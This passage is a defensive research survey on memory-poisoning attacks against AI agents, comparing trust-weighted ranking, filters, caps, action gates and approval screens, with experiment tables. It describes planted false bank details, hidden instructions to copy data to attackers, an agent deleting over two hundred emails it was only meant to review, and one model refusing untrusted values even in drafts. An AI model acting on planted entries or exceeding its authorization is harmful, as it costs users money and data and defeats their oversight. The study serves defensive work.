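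A test of conflicting entries by Ganesh S comes fairly close, although it had no attacker and used a single search system. It contained 50 pairs, each with a verified fact and a contradictory, unverified claim from a chat. The system raises the scores of verified entries. The right entry came first in all 50 cases when each pair had its own store, but in only 9 when all the pairs shared one. Ganesh S attributes the failures to words such as "balance" and "quota", which occur in many of the pairs and led the search to return an entry from the wrong pair. An assistant with dozens of suppliers would have a similar store, full of short entries that differ only in a name and a number.

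## Ranking memories by trust as well as relevance

A search can use trust in four ways. One is to raise the scores of verified entries so that they rank above unverified ones, as the system that Ganesh S tested does.

| Method | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score bonus | Trusted entries gain points, or untrusted entries lose them | A small bonus can't outweigh a close match, and a large one outweighs every match |
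| Hard filter | The search ignores untrusted entries | It can never find Birch's account |
| Separate searches | Each tier has its own search and its own number of results | Planted and genuine untrusted entries still compete with each other |
| Cap | One ranking covers all tiers, but only a fixed number of untrusted entries may appear in the results | Planted entries can take all the places under the cap |

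### How large a bonus has to be

Aegis uses a score bonus. It fetches more entries than it needs and re-ranks them by a weighted sum, which Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, the company behind Aegis, analyses in *Utility Under Attack*. Without its terms for age, past usefulness and other metadata, the sum is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

In the experiments, trust is 0.7 for the genuine conversation and 0 for untrusted entries. A planted entry with similarity s_p therefore ranks above a genuine trusted entry with similarity s_g when

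w_s × s_p > w_s × s_g + w_t × 0.7

or, after rearranging,

s_p − s_g > (w_t × 0.7) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest advantage in similarity that the bonus can overcome. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's sentence introducing the formula but correct in a figure caption.) Aegis shipped with a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, which give a margin of 0.175. Karunanidhi also tried weights of 0.45 and 0.35 respectively, which give a margin of 0.544. The false exchanges in the attack reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. Of the two settings, only the second had a large enough margin to overcome that.

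Suppose the user asks for Alder's account number. The user's own statement has a similarity of 0.55 to the question, and the web page's false claim has 0.87.

| Entry | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's account ends in 318 (user) | 0.55 | 0.330 + 0.105 = 0.435 | 0.248 + 0.245 = 0.493 |
| Alder's account ends in 907 (web page) | 0.87 | 0.522 | 0.392 |

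The raised weights give the right order here, but they can also hide a correct entry that is untrusted. If the user asks about Birch and the only correct entry is the email, with a similarity of 0.80, the email scores 0.360. A trusted note that the user likes to pay invoices on Fridays has a similarity of only 0.40 but scores 0.180 + 0.245, or 0.425, and ranks higher. If the search returns fifteen entries, the email is left out of the results once fifteen trusted entries have a similarity above 0.26. That would happen easily in a store full of notes about suppliers and payments. Even an untrusted entry that matched the question perfectly would score only 0.45, less than a trusted entry with a similarity of 0.46.

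### What the two settings did under attack

Karunanidhi tested both settings on the 120 LongMemEval questions from the false-statement attack.

| Run | Accuracy | Utility retained | False entries in 15 results | False entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Attack, no trust bonus | 0.300 | 35% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 3.0 | 87% |
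| Attack, raised weights | 0.475 | 56% | 1.3 | 2% |

The bonus that was on by default in a released product added two correct answers out of 120, a difference that could easily be chance. It moved a false entry out of first place for 13% of questions, but all three false entries stayed in the results, where the model still read them.

The raised bonus helped, but accuracy was still far below 0.850, even though a false entry almost never ranked first. A planted entry evidently has to drop out of the results altogether, not just rank below the genuine one, and that takes a larger margin.

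The last column also shows that the attacker's advantage varied a lot. For roughly 13% of questions it was too small to overcome a margin of 0.175, and for 2% it was large enough to overcome a margin of 0.544. Setting the weight by the average advantage will therefore leave many questions unprotected.

### When untrusted entries hold the answer

In these runs every false entry was labeled untrusted and every genuine one trusted, so the label alone was enough to identify the false entries. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the memory, Corpus M and Corpus N, in which some genuine content is labeled untrusted.

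| | Corpus M | Corpus N |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine content labelled untrusted | A fifth of the exchanges that don't hold the answer | The exchanges that hold the answer |
| Planted content | The same false exchanges | None |
| Accuracy without the bonus | 0.317 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy with the raised bonus | 0.700 | 0.042 |
| Needed evidence found with the raised bonus | 99% | 0% |

The bonus worked even though about 94% of the untrusted content in Corpus M was harmless, so it doesn't depend on a label that identifies the poison. However, the corpus is an extreme case that favours the defence, because none of the untrusted content was needed for an answer. The agent lost nothing when the bonus removed that content, and it had fewer distracting entries to read. Karunanidhi therefore calls the score of 0.700 an upper bound. Fewer distractions can hardly explain the whole rise from 0.475, though,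 since the agent scored 0.850 with all of them present and no attack.

In Corpus N, the opposite extreme, all the evidence was untrusted. With the raised bonus, the search lost the evidence for all 120 questions. In 96% of its answers, the agent said that it didn't know, which is better than making up an answer. Most real stores will fall between the two extremes. According to *Utility Under Attack*, the loss should grow in proportion to the share of untrusted evidence, so an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted sources would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. For the firm with two suppliers, one of which sent its details by email, the loss is half.

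An attacker could hide genuine information from the agent without planting anything false, by ensuring that the information arrives only through an untrusted channel. An overcautious integration that labels a good source as untrusted would have the same effect by accident.

The raised bonus also excluded genuine untrusted evidence more completely than it excluded the poison. False exchanges still filled 1.3 of the fifteen places in the earlier attack, while the genuine evidence in Corpus N filled none. Both had the same trust value, but the false exchanges matched the questions more closely.

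Karunanidhi concludes that an additive bonus has no usable setting, although the experiments covered only two. A weight between them might protect more questions with trusted answers while losing fewer of the others. But no weight can help with Birch, because entries in the same tier get the same bonus and stay in the same order relative to each other. If the false number matches the question better than Birch's email does, any bonus large enough to remove the false number also removes the email.

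### Multiplying scores instead of adding to them

According to Quantify Labs' project page, *Aegis Memory*, every Aegis query combines dense and lexical results by reciprocal rank fusion. The experiments above used embeddings alone, and adding the same bonus of 0.105 to a fused score would be a serious mistake. With k at 60, an entry that comes first in both lists scores 2/61, or 0.033, so the bonus would put every trusted candidate above every untrusted one.

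Multiplying the score by a trust factor avoids this difference in scale but not the underlying problem. Suppose the software halves the fused score of untrusted entries. An untrusted entry that comes first in both lists then scores 1/61. A trusted entry at rank r in both lists has the same score when

2 / (60 + r) = 1 / 61

which gives r = 62. The sixty trusted entries at ranks 2 to 61 would all come out ahead of the best match in the store.

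Much smaller deductions have a similar effect. A 15% deduction is enough to push that entry out of the top ten if trusted entries hold places 2 to 11 in both lists. A 3% deduction would drop it below a trusted entry that comes second in one list and third in the other, but the model would still read both.

Gao and colleagues tested their memory attacks against a search that multiplies each entry's relevance by a weight for its source: 1.0 for the original context, 0.7 for a user message, 0.4 for a tool result and 0.3 for a message from another agent. The success rate fell from 52% to 17% for attacks spread over several entries, but hardly changed for attacks with a single entry (45% to 44%) or dormant attacks (77% to 72%).

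The search returned only three entries, which probably explains the difference. An attack in several parts fails if one part drops out of the top three, whereas a single planted entry only has to stay there itself. Also, 481 of the 1,227 attacks arrived as user messages, and the deduction for those was small.

Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94%, but this is weak evidence that the weighting does no harm in normal use. The memories in those runs held only original context, which had the full weight of 1.0, so there were no genuine tool results for the weighting to rank lower.

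*MAP-Graph* multiplies similarity by a trust value that covers all of an entry's recorded ancestors. An untrusted ancestor alone reduces the score by three quarters, so an untrusted entry with a similarity of 0.87 would rank below an otherwise equal trusted one with 0.22. Removing the trust value raised the share of unsafe actions from 1.5% to 8.6%. However, without a separate check before each action, 35% of poisoned actions went ahead even with trust-based ranking. An agent with no memory let through 34%, so many of these failures probably had nothing to do with retrieval.

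### Where the trust values come from

Poor trust values can make the bonus harmful even without an attack. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared memory for several agents that debate a question. Its trust score depended partly on whether the people and things in a claim already appeared in the memory. This was true of all the planted false answers but only 53% of the correct ones, so a false answer could score higher than a correct one that was new to the memory.

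Removing trust from the ranking let the search find 62% of the needed evidence, up from 43%. Answers improved slightly, though this could be chance, and one more of the 51 attacks succeeded. A tier that depends only on the source avoids this particular fault.

Sunil and colleagues reduce an entry's trust as it ages, hoping that old poisoned entries will lose influence. Like a bonus for recent entries, this would favor a newly planted page over an account number that the user gave years ago.

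A system could also learn how much to trust each source from its record. However, *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that if the system wrongly marks some share of an honest source's material as poisoned, that source's record looks the same as the record of one that plants poison at that rate.

### Hard filters

A hard filter is easy to understand, and a planted entry can't get past it by matching the question more closely. It suits questions that only a trusted source should answer, such as what the user has authorized.

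A filter that admits only documents on an approved list excludes new information along with new attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a filter. It blocked all passages from poisoned documents, but it would also block a genuine amendment to the regulations until somebody registered it, and users need new amendments most.

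In the test, excluding an unregistered amendment seemed to do no harm only because the filter had a gap. LightRAG also extracts descriptions of entities and relationships from each document, and the filter did not check these. The amendment's wording reached the model through them in 14 of the 16 cases that the researchers could measure. Poisoned text could reach the model the same way, so a filter on an agent's memory has to cover summaries and extracted facts as well as the original entries.

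The filter should also run before the search picks its top results. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a defence for document search, first takes the closest matches and then scores them:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source check drops any document that scores below 0.35 overall. A document with a full source score always passes, because that alone adds 0.45. But if planted documents fill all the places in the initial search, genuine ones never reach the check, and dropping the planted ones leaves the model with nothing. The paper suggests moving the check into the search itself.

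An attacker could also exploit the consistency score by planting several copies of a document, since the copies would agree with each other. A document with a source score of zero and a relevance of 0.87 passes if its consistency is just over 0.5.

### Would a cap have helped?

Karunanidhi proposes capping untrusted entries' share of the results, but did not build the cap. The published figures allow a rough test of the idea.

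In the undefended run, false exchanges filled only three of the fifteen places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have removed two of them, but that might not help much, because accuracy was only 0.475 with the raised bonus, even though an average of 1.3 false exchanges remained.

A cap would also have removed genuine evidence. In Corpus N without the bonus, untrusted evidence filled 51% of the results, or between seven and eight places, so a cap of three would have discarded more than half of it. That would still be far better than losing all of it, and three entries may be enough for a question about one fact, but answers to questions that draw on several conversations would probably be worse.

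A cap does prevent flooding. Without one, an attacker who plants fifty copies of a false claim could fill all fifteen places and push out everything the user said. With a cap of three, at least twelve places remain for trusted entries. The experiment used only three planted false exchanges per question, so it did not test this.

For Birch, a cap could make matters worse. Suppose the attacker has put the number 907 on three websites, and all three pages match the question better than Birch's email. Without a cap, the email would probably rank fourth, and the model would read both numbers. With a cap of three, it would read only 907. *Utility Under Attack* argues that a cap cannot reduce genuine evidence to zero because it reserves space. But that space is open to any untrusted entry, so an attacker can fill it.

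### Searching each tier separately

With separate searches, the software might take the ten best trusted entries and the five best untrusted ones. Untrusted entries then can't displace trusted ones, and Birch's email competes only with other untrusted entries, so the Friday note can't push it out. The second search should take little extra computation, because the software embeds the query only once.

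Two defences from earlier sections already work somewhat like this. One is PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, in which the agent and the quarantined reader search separate stores, so trusted and untrusted entries are never ranked against each other.

Li and colleagues separately limit how many claims and how many supporting passages a search returns. Their system excludes any claim whose source lacks the required authority, however closely the claim matches the query. With GPT-4o-mini on MPBench, attack success stayed between 6.2% and 7.1% across the limits they tried. A builder of such a system can return more entries to improve recall without much extra risk. Because the system also filters claims by authority, the result doesn't show what the separate limits would achieve alone.

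The guarantee in *SMSR* (2026) also depends on a number instead of a score. It requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned entries, and it relies on sampling entries at random without judging their content. If the labels are right, a cap on untrusted entries might supply such a limit for the search results. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of a simple cap by trust tier on an agent's memory.

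### Showing conflicting claims together

Copies of one false claim can use up the untrusted places even with a cap or a separate search. To prevent this, the software could group entries that answer the same question and give each different answer one place. Three pages with 907 and one email with 552 would then take up two places, and the model would read both numbers.

Khan and colleagues tested this kind of grouping. In their system, three agents running GPT-OSS-120B debate each question for two rounds, and another call to the model picks the answer. For 122 questions, the researchers planted a false claim that contradicted a true one and was dated 30 days after it. The memory passed on either its top-ranked claim alone or all the conflicting claims, along with each claim's author, trust score and amount of supporting evidence.

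| Memory passes on | Answer F1 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top-ranked claim | 0.116 | 22 of 122 |
| All conflicting claims | 0.456 | 7 of 122 |

The agents processed almost the same amount of text. The ranking put newer claims first, so an attacker who controlled the date could make the false claim rank first. Once the agents had both claims, they could overrule the ranking.

This works only if the search finds both claims. The search found the planted contradiction for 12 of 51 attacked questions when it considered 40 candidate facts per question, and for 40 of the 51 when it considered 200. A builder should fetch many candidates and group them before cutting the list down to what the model will read.

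The result comes from one model in a debate, and a single agent might judge conflicts worse. The agents could also compare a planted claim with one from the original conversation. Given two untrusted claims about Birch, the model would detect the conflict but might be unable to determine which claim is true.

### Choosing a setting from your own data

A builder can find out whether any bonus would work by measuring similarities in the agent's own store. The steps below assume a search that returns ten entries.

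1. Collect real questions with known answers, and sort them by the tier of the entry that holds the answer. The share of questions with only an untrusted answer is roughly what a hard filter would lose.
2. For each question, write a few plain false entries that reuse its wording. Measure the similarity of the false entries, the genuine entry and the tenth-best trusted entry.
3. For questions with a trusted answer, subtract the similarity of the tenth trusted entry from that of the closest false entry. The margin must be larger than this to keep the false entry out of the results. If the false claim about Alder has 0.87 and the tenth trusted entry has 0.42, the margin must exceed 0.45.
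4. For questions with an untrusted answer, do the same with the genuine entry. The margin must be smaller than this to keep the genuine entry in. If Birch's email has 0.70 and the tenth trusted entry again has 0.42, the margin must be below 0.28. No single bonus would then work for both suppliers.
5. If one margin does suit nearly all the questions, multiply it by the similarity weight and divide by the gap between the tiers to get the trust weight. A margin of 0.30, a similarity weight of 0.60 and a gap of 0.7 give a trust weight of 0.26. Planted entries will still compete with genuine untrusted ones.
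6. If no margin works, search the tiers separately. Keep ten places for trusted entries, group untrusted entries that give the same answer, and add untrusted places until the search finds nearly all the genuine answers with the false entries in the store.
7. Test the chosen method with no attack, with harmless untrusted entries, and with planted ones. This need not be expensive: Karunanidhi's four runs on Corpus M and Corpus N cost $11.22 in model fees.
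8. Compare methods at equal recall, so that none looks safer just because it finds less. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) does this by extending each method's list until it contains a set share of the needed entries. Count the planted entries in that list instead of taking their percentage, which a method could lower by adding irrelevant but harmless entries.
9. Repeat the measurements when the embedding model changes or the store grows. In a larger store, the tenth trusted entry will usually be closer to the question, so a bonus that once left room for Birch's email may later exclude it.

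## Deciding what a retrieved memory may cause

Any search that can find Birch's email can also find the web page with the false account number, because both entries are untrusted and answer the same question. Better ranking can't solve this, so the system also needs rules about what the agent may do with an entry after the model has read it.

### Reading, drafting and acting

An agent can use a memory to answer a question, to prepare a draft or to take a consequential action, and a false entry does different damage in each case. A reasonable policy looks like this:

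| Use | Entry from the user | Untrusted entry | If the entry is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | State it | State it with its source | The user may believe it |
| Drafting | Fill it in | Fill it in, marked as unconfirmed | Somebody may approve the draft without checking |
| Acting | Go ahead | Ask the user or find independent confirmation | The money or data may be gone for good |

If the assistant writes the false number 907 into a draft payment sheet and the user later tells it to pay everything on the sheet, the number becomes part of the user's own request. The sheet should therefore keep each value's label, and the software should check those labels again at the time of payment.

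*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) defines a consequential action more broadly, as any action whose effect leaves the agent's own process, outlasts the session or changes something that another person or program will read later. Under that definition, even saving a shared payment sheet needs a check. This is safer, but it would interrupt the user over changes that are easy to undo.

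### Showing the label to the model

The simplest way to apply such a policy is to put each entry's label in the model's context and let the model decide. The idea predates agent memory. In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Developers have also trained models to give less weight to instructions that arrive through tools. Motwani suggests that this training may be why some models follow labels on memories, but does not test the explanation.

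Zhan and colleagues got the best results for visible labels. They found that seven models could not tell authorized claims from unauthorized ones, and in the same experiment they also tried adding a warning, the source or a correct label.

| What the model saw | Took an unauthorized action | Completed an authorized task |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
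| The claim with its source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The label made the models selective about which actions they took, whereas the general warning reduced actions of all kinds. Naming the source in the sentence helped only a little. GPT-5.4 mini still took 33% of the unauthorized actions with the label and 13% with both, while the other six models stayed below 2%.

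Smaller models make less use of source and date information. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on conflicts between an outdated memory and a current fact. Adding the source and date of each item raised accuracy from 49% to 79% for the smallest model and from 41% to 95% for the largest. Only the two largest models reached 90%. When they removed the outdated item before giving the model its input, all four models scored at least 95%.

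A later date can also lead a model to follow an outdated note. The largest model ignored a plain outdated note every time, but followed it every time when the researchers made it look newer and more plausible. Dating the note just one day later than the current fact caused a jump in errors, and the larger models, which read dates more accurately, were more susceptible. Keeping a heading that marked the item as a note removed this jump.

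The finding comes from accidental conflicts and fairly weak models, but it is relevant to Birch because the assistant saved the fraudulent page after the email. Showing both dates could make the false number look like the current one.

### Checking at an action gate

An action gate is a check outside the model that allows a consequential action, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation. It works even if the model doesn't follow an instruction or has lost it from its context. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026 the agent lost that instruction while compacting its context, then deleted over two hundred messages it was only supposed to review. No attacker was involved. A gate on the delete function would still have required the owner's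 confirmation.

Maloyan and Namiot make the general argument for a gate. They tested a warning that OpenClaw, an open-source agent in MPBench, places around outside content. In their scenario, an email recommends a daily "health check" that reports to the attacker's web address, and the agent saves a note about it. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The model had both the warning and the note in its context, but in 19 of 20 trials it created a scheduled job that reported to the attacker.

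This was a small test of one unnamed model. It was also a hard test for any warning, because the user had asked for exactly what the email described, without knowing that this included the attacker's address. Maloyan and Namiot also point to adaptive attacks that beat defences inside the model's context at least 90% of the time across twelve settings, though those were not tests of source labels.

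Their gate allows an action a under this condition:

allow(a) ⇔ known(a) ∧ (S(a) ⊆ T ∨ approved(a))

Here known(a) means that a is a recognized kind of action and the software has a source for every input. S(a) is the set of sources behind everything in the model's context, and T is the set of trusted sources. The last term, approved(a), means the user has approved this exact action, once, through a channel the model can't write to.

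Because S(a) covers the whole context, a single retrieved web page makes the gate trigger a prompt for every action. If Birch's email were in the context, even a payment to Alder, whose account the user typed in, would trigger one. Louck's gate checks only the entries that support the value in question, so it triggers fewer prompts, but the software has to trace each value.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that their rule holds under seven conditions, one of which is that every read and write passes through the software's checkpoints. They have built five of the ten checkpoints and left measurements of attacks and overhead to a later study. There is more evidence for Louck's gate. It reduced the success rate of four published memory attacks from 38% to zero on eight models, and made each decision in about a millionth of a second.

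### Six models, with labels shown and enforced

In November 2026, Motwani compared visible and enforced labels on the same tasks. In the back-office simulation described earlier, six models handled payout accounts, billing contacts and report recipients for twenty invented companies over 60 sessions. The user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, as Birch's account did.

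Each run also had 30 planted items. Ten were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Ten contradicted something the user had said, like the false claim about Alder. The other ten supplied a detail the user had never given. Each planted item was followed, 1 to 40 sessions later, by a request that depended on it. Each model had five runs with different random seeds, for a total of 150 planted items.

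The three conditions were:

- **No defence.** Entries had no source, and every five sessions the software merged entries on the same topic and kept the newest value.
- **Labels shown.** The model saw each entry's trust level and sources, but nothing stopped it from using an untrusted entry. Merged entries took the lowest trust level of their parts.
- **Labels enforced.** The software never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones, and ranked the user's own statements above everything else. An untrusted entry could not start an action by itself. If a requested action needed an untrusted value, the software showed the value and its source to the user and asked for confirmation. It saved an approved value as the user's own statement.

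The simulated user approved every correct value and one in ten planted values. An attack succeeded if the agent used the planted value in a request to act, or carried out the planted instruction.

| Model | Planted items saved | Success, no defence | Success, labels shown | Success, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
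| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models came from what they saved. Once an item was in memory, the attack usually succeeded. Showing the labels was nearly enough to stop the attacks on four models, but not on Terra or Llama. Under enforcement, the only attacks that succeeded were on Llama, and all of them went through prompts that the simulated user had approved.

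When the model saw both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. Even Llama did this. Visible labels would therefore protect the payment to Alder with any of these models, as long as the software hadn't merged the two entries. The models differed when they had only untrusted entries to go on, as with Birch:

| Model | Used an untrusted entry to act | Used one in a draft |
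|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 347 of 349 | 171 of 171 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 145 of 214 | 107 of 114 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 196 | 77 of 109 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 275 | 74 of 156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 94 | 8 of 91 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 197 | 0 of 155 |

Sonnet never acted on an untrusted entry but used one in nearly half of its drafts, which is close to the policy in the first table. Gemini refused to use untrusted entries even in drafts, which would frustrate a user who only wanted a payment sheet to check. Planted values in drafts did not count as successful attacks, so they could still reach the user's documents even when the success rate was zero.

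These results explain why earlier work disagreed about visible labels. Some models treat them as binding and others ignore them. A builder can test how a model treats labels, but an update could change its behaviour without notice, so a gate is worth having even if the current model passes.

The labels are worth showing even when there is a gate. A gate covers only actions, so the labels are the model's only guide when it answers questions or writes drafts.

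All the planted texts came from fixed templates not adapted to the labels or the models. An attacker who wrote text to make a model disregard a label would presumably do better against visible labels than these templates did. The gate's rules don't depend on the text's wording, although the user's answer to a prompt may.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

Motwani ran the same workload without planted items to measure the drawbacks of enforcement. The table covers requests with a known right answer. The first three columns of figures give the share of these requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, and the last three show what happened to the rest under enforcement.

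| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Software asked for confirmation | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
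| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reached the same 86% because of how the workload was built. Each of the 15 genuine outside details needed one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. The software then kept the user's answer as a trusted entry that didn't expire. With n outside details and N requests, the share completed without the user is

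1 − n / N = 1 − 15 / 105 = 0.86

How often the agent has to ask depends on how many different outside facts it uses, because it asks about each one only once. If the firm pays Birch every month, the assistant has to ask about the account only in the first month. If Birch changes banks, it has to ask again.

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku responded to the untrusted label by asking the user, so the software gate never had to intervene. Llama tried to use the value, and the gate asked the user to confirm it. Confirming is probably less work for the user than answering an open question, because the screen already shows the value and its source. If confirmed requests count as completed, Llama completed 96% of requests and Terra 92%.

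The simulated user always knew the right answer and gave it at once. A real user might have to look for an old invoice, and some would give a wrong number. The workload also eventually used every outside fact, and none of the facts changed.

### Why visible labels led to repeated questions

The most careful models completed fewer requests without involving the user when labels were shown but not enforced than when they were enforced. With unenforced labels, Sonnet completed 75% of requests this way, compared with 86% under enforcement, and Gemini completed 70% with unenforced labels. Merging caused the drop by making the user's own statements untrusted and giving them an expiry date.

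Suppose Sonnet asks about Birch's account, and the user types the number ending in 552. At the next consolidation, the software merges this answer with Birch's email. A month later, Sonnet sees an untrusted entry and asks again. With no attacker present, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user and 54 of Haiku's 129 were about details the user had already supplied.

Llama completed more requests with labels shown (93%) than with labels enforced (86%), because it used the untrusted values without asking.

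This comparison is slightly unfair to visible labels because the enforced condition both added the gate and stopped the software from merging trusted and untrusted entries. A system that shows labels and keeps the entries separate would probably avoid most of the repeated questions. It might also resist attacks better if, as Motwani suspects, merging destroyed some of the trusted entries that models would otherwise have chosen.

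### How this fits with Louck's full utility

Louck reports that TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions, but this figure counts only actions that had the required confirmations from trusted sources. TMA-NM left the rest to the user. The figure therefore need not contradict a fall to 86%, because all 15 outside details in Motwani's workload lacked such confirmations, and the enforced rules could confirm them only through the user.

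If trusted sources could confirm c of the outside details, the share completed without the user would be

1 − (n − c) / N

The figure would be 95% with ten of the fifteen confirmed and 100% with all of them confirmed. The two results are therefore compatible, and how far a real firm falls below 100% depends on how many of its suppliers can be confirmed both in its register and by its bank. Louck has no figures on how often two such sources exist in practice.

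The schemes also differ in how long an approval lasts.

| Scheme | What an approval covers | Next month's payment to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Louck | One payment of a given amount to a given account | Asks again, unless two sources confirm the account |
| Maloyan and Namiot | One exact action | Asks again |
| Motwani | The value, saved as the user's statement | Goes ahead |
| PerMIT, single value | The value, for one tool | Goes ahead |
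| PerMIT, batch of values | Each value, for that batch only | Asks again |

The last row comes from the design by Jiang and colleagues. When the user approves a whole batch, the software makes no lasting trusted copies, so a number the user overlooked among thirty others can't be used again without a new check.

Single-use approvals limit the damage from one mistake, but they require the user to approve every payment. For a regular supplier, a sensible compromise is to save the approved account for payments to that supplier only, and to ask again if the account changes or the amount is unusually large. Louck similarly suggests stricter rules for riskier actions, with two independent confirmations for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments or changes to permissions, and a fresh approval from the user for the most dangerous actions.

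### When the record of a permission is wrong

A gate can also fail because the memory is wrong about what the user or the company has allowed. Cerruti and colleagues tested this without an attacker. One model kept a running record of who could approve what in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, and another model acted on requests using only that record.

In one example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later an accounting record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and the buyer's next order for refreshments goes through.

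When the structured records contained a false permission, the acting model used it in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the model used the false permission in 1 of 390 trials. Changing the acting model made almost no difference, so a more cautious model would probably not have helped.

Cerruti and colleagues then tried source filtering, which deletes a permission if any source it cites lacks the authority to grant it. The share of unauthorized requests that were acted on fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests acted on also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2% overall and to 28% in finance. The filter had deleted many valid permissions because the record also cited a colleague who had no authority.

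This filter applies to stored records, so it doesn't have the same drawbacks as an action gate. But a gate with the same rule would produce the same error. If an entry cites both the user's confirmation of Birch's account and the email, a gate that requires every source to be trusted would block the payment. This is another reason to save the user's confirmation as a separate entry.

Filtering by source also left some false permissions in place, because a record can cite the right manager but contain the wrong limits. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third block of events worked better. Averaged over the three fields, it reduced unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3% and increased legitimate actions from 94.5% to 96.0%. However, it required up to three times as much input text, and errors could return with later updates. It would be safer to have the manager enter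 important details, such as spending limits, in a form that the gate reads directly, so that no model has to summarize them.

### Asking about Birch's account

The agent will usually have to ask the user to approve the genuine payment to Birch, so the wording of that question matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 user reports about agents and files, and 31 of them involved approval prompts that didn't give the user enough information. It gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains.

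The prompt "Allow payment to account 552?" has a similar fault. The number looks no more or less suspicious than 907, and the facts that would help the user are in the memory store. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how agents add this new problem to the older ones with permission screens, since the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

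A better screen for Birch might contain the following.

| On the screen | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Pay Birch Freight £250, as you asked today | The user can check that the payment matches the request |
| Account ending in 552 (the real screen gives the full number) | The user approves the exact value that the bank will receive |
| You have not confirmed this account before | Separates a new account from a routine payment |
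| Source: email of 17 March from Birch's verified billing address | The software recorded this itself |
| A web page saved on 2 April gives a different account, ending in 907 | The conflict is a reason to check |
| To check, call Birch on a number from a contract or an old paper invoice | A number in the email or on the page could belong to the attacker |
| "Don't pay yet", "I have checked 552" or "Use another account" | The user can stop without having to decide which number is right |

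The software should write this text from its own records because hostile text could influence anything the model writes. The software sets the labels for the same reason. Maloyan and Namiot also warn that a harmful action can look harmless on an approval screen. Showing the full details helps, but people make mistakes when they compare long strings, so the screen should highlight the digits that differ between 552 and 907.

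The screen that asks a user to confirm a bank transfer should default to "Don't pay yet", because a transfer can be hard to reverse. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action was what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The software should save the screen's contents with the user's answer so that there is a record to check.

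For a large first payment, the software could ask the user for the account number before showing the one it found. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this kind of step because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion when they see it before forming their own view. A user who types 552 from an old invoice has checked the number, whereas one who clicks "yes" may not have read it. The extra work is easier to justify if the software asks only once for each supplier, rather than at every payment.

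### Users who approve without reading

Even a good confirmation screen doesn't protect users who approve without reading it. With enforcement on, Motwani varied the chance that the simulated user would approve a planted value, and the table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Chance of approving a planted value | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
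| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| The other three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

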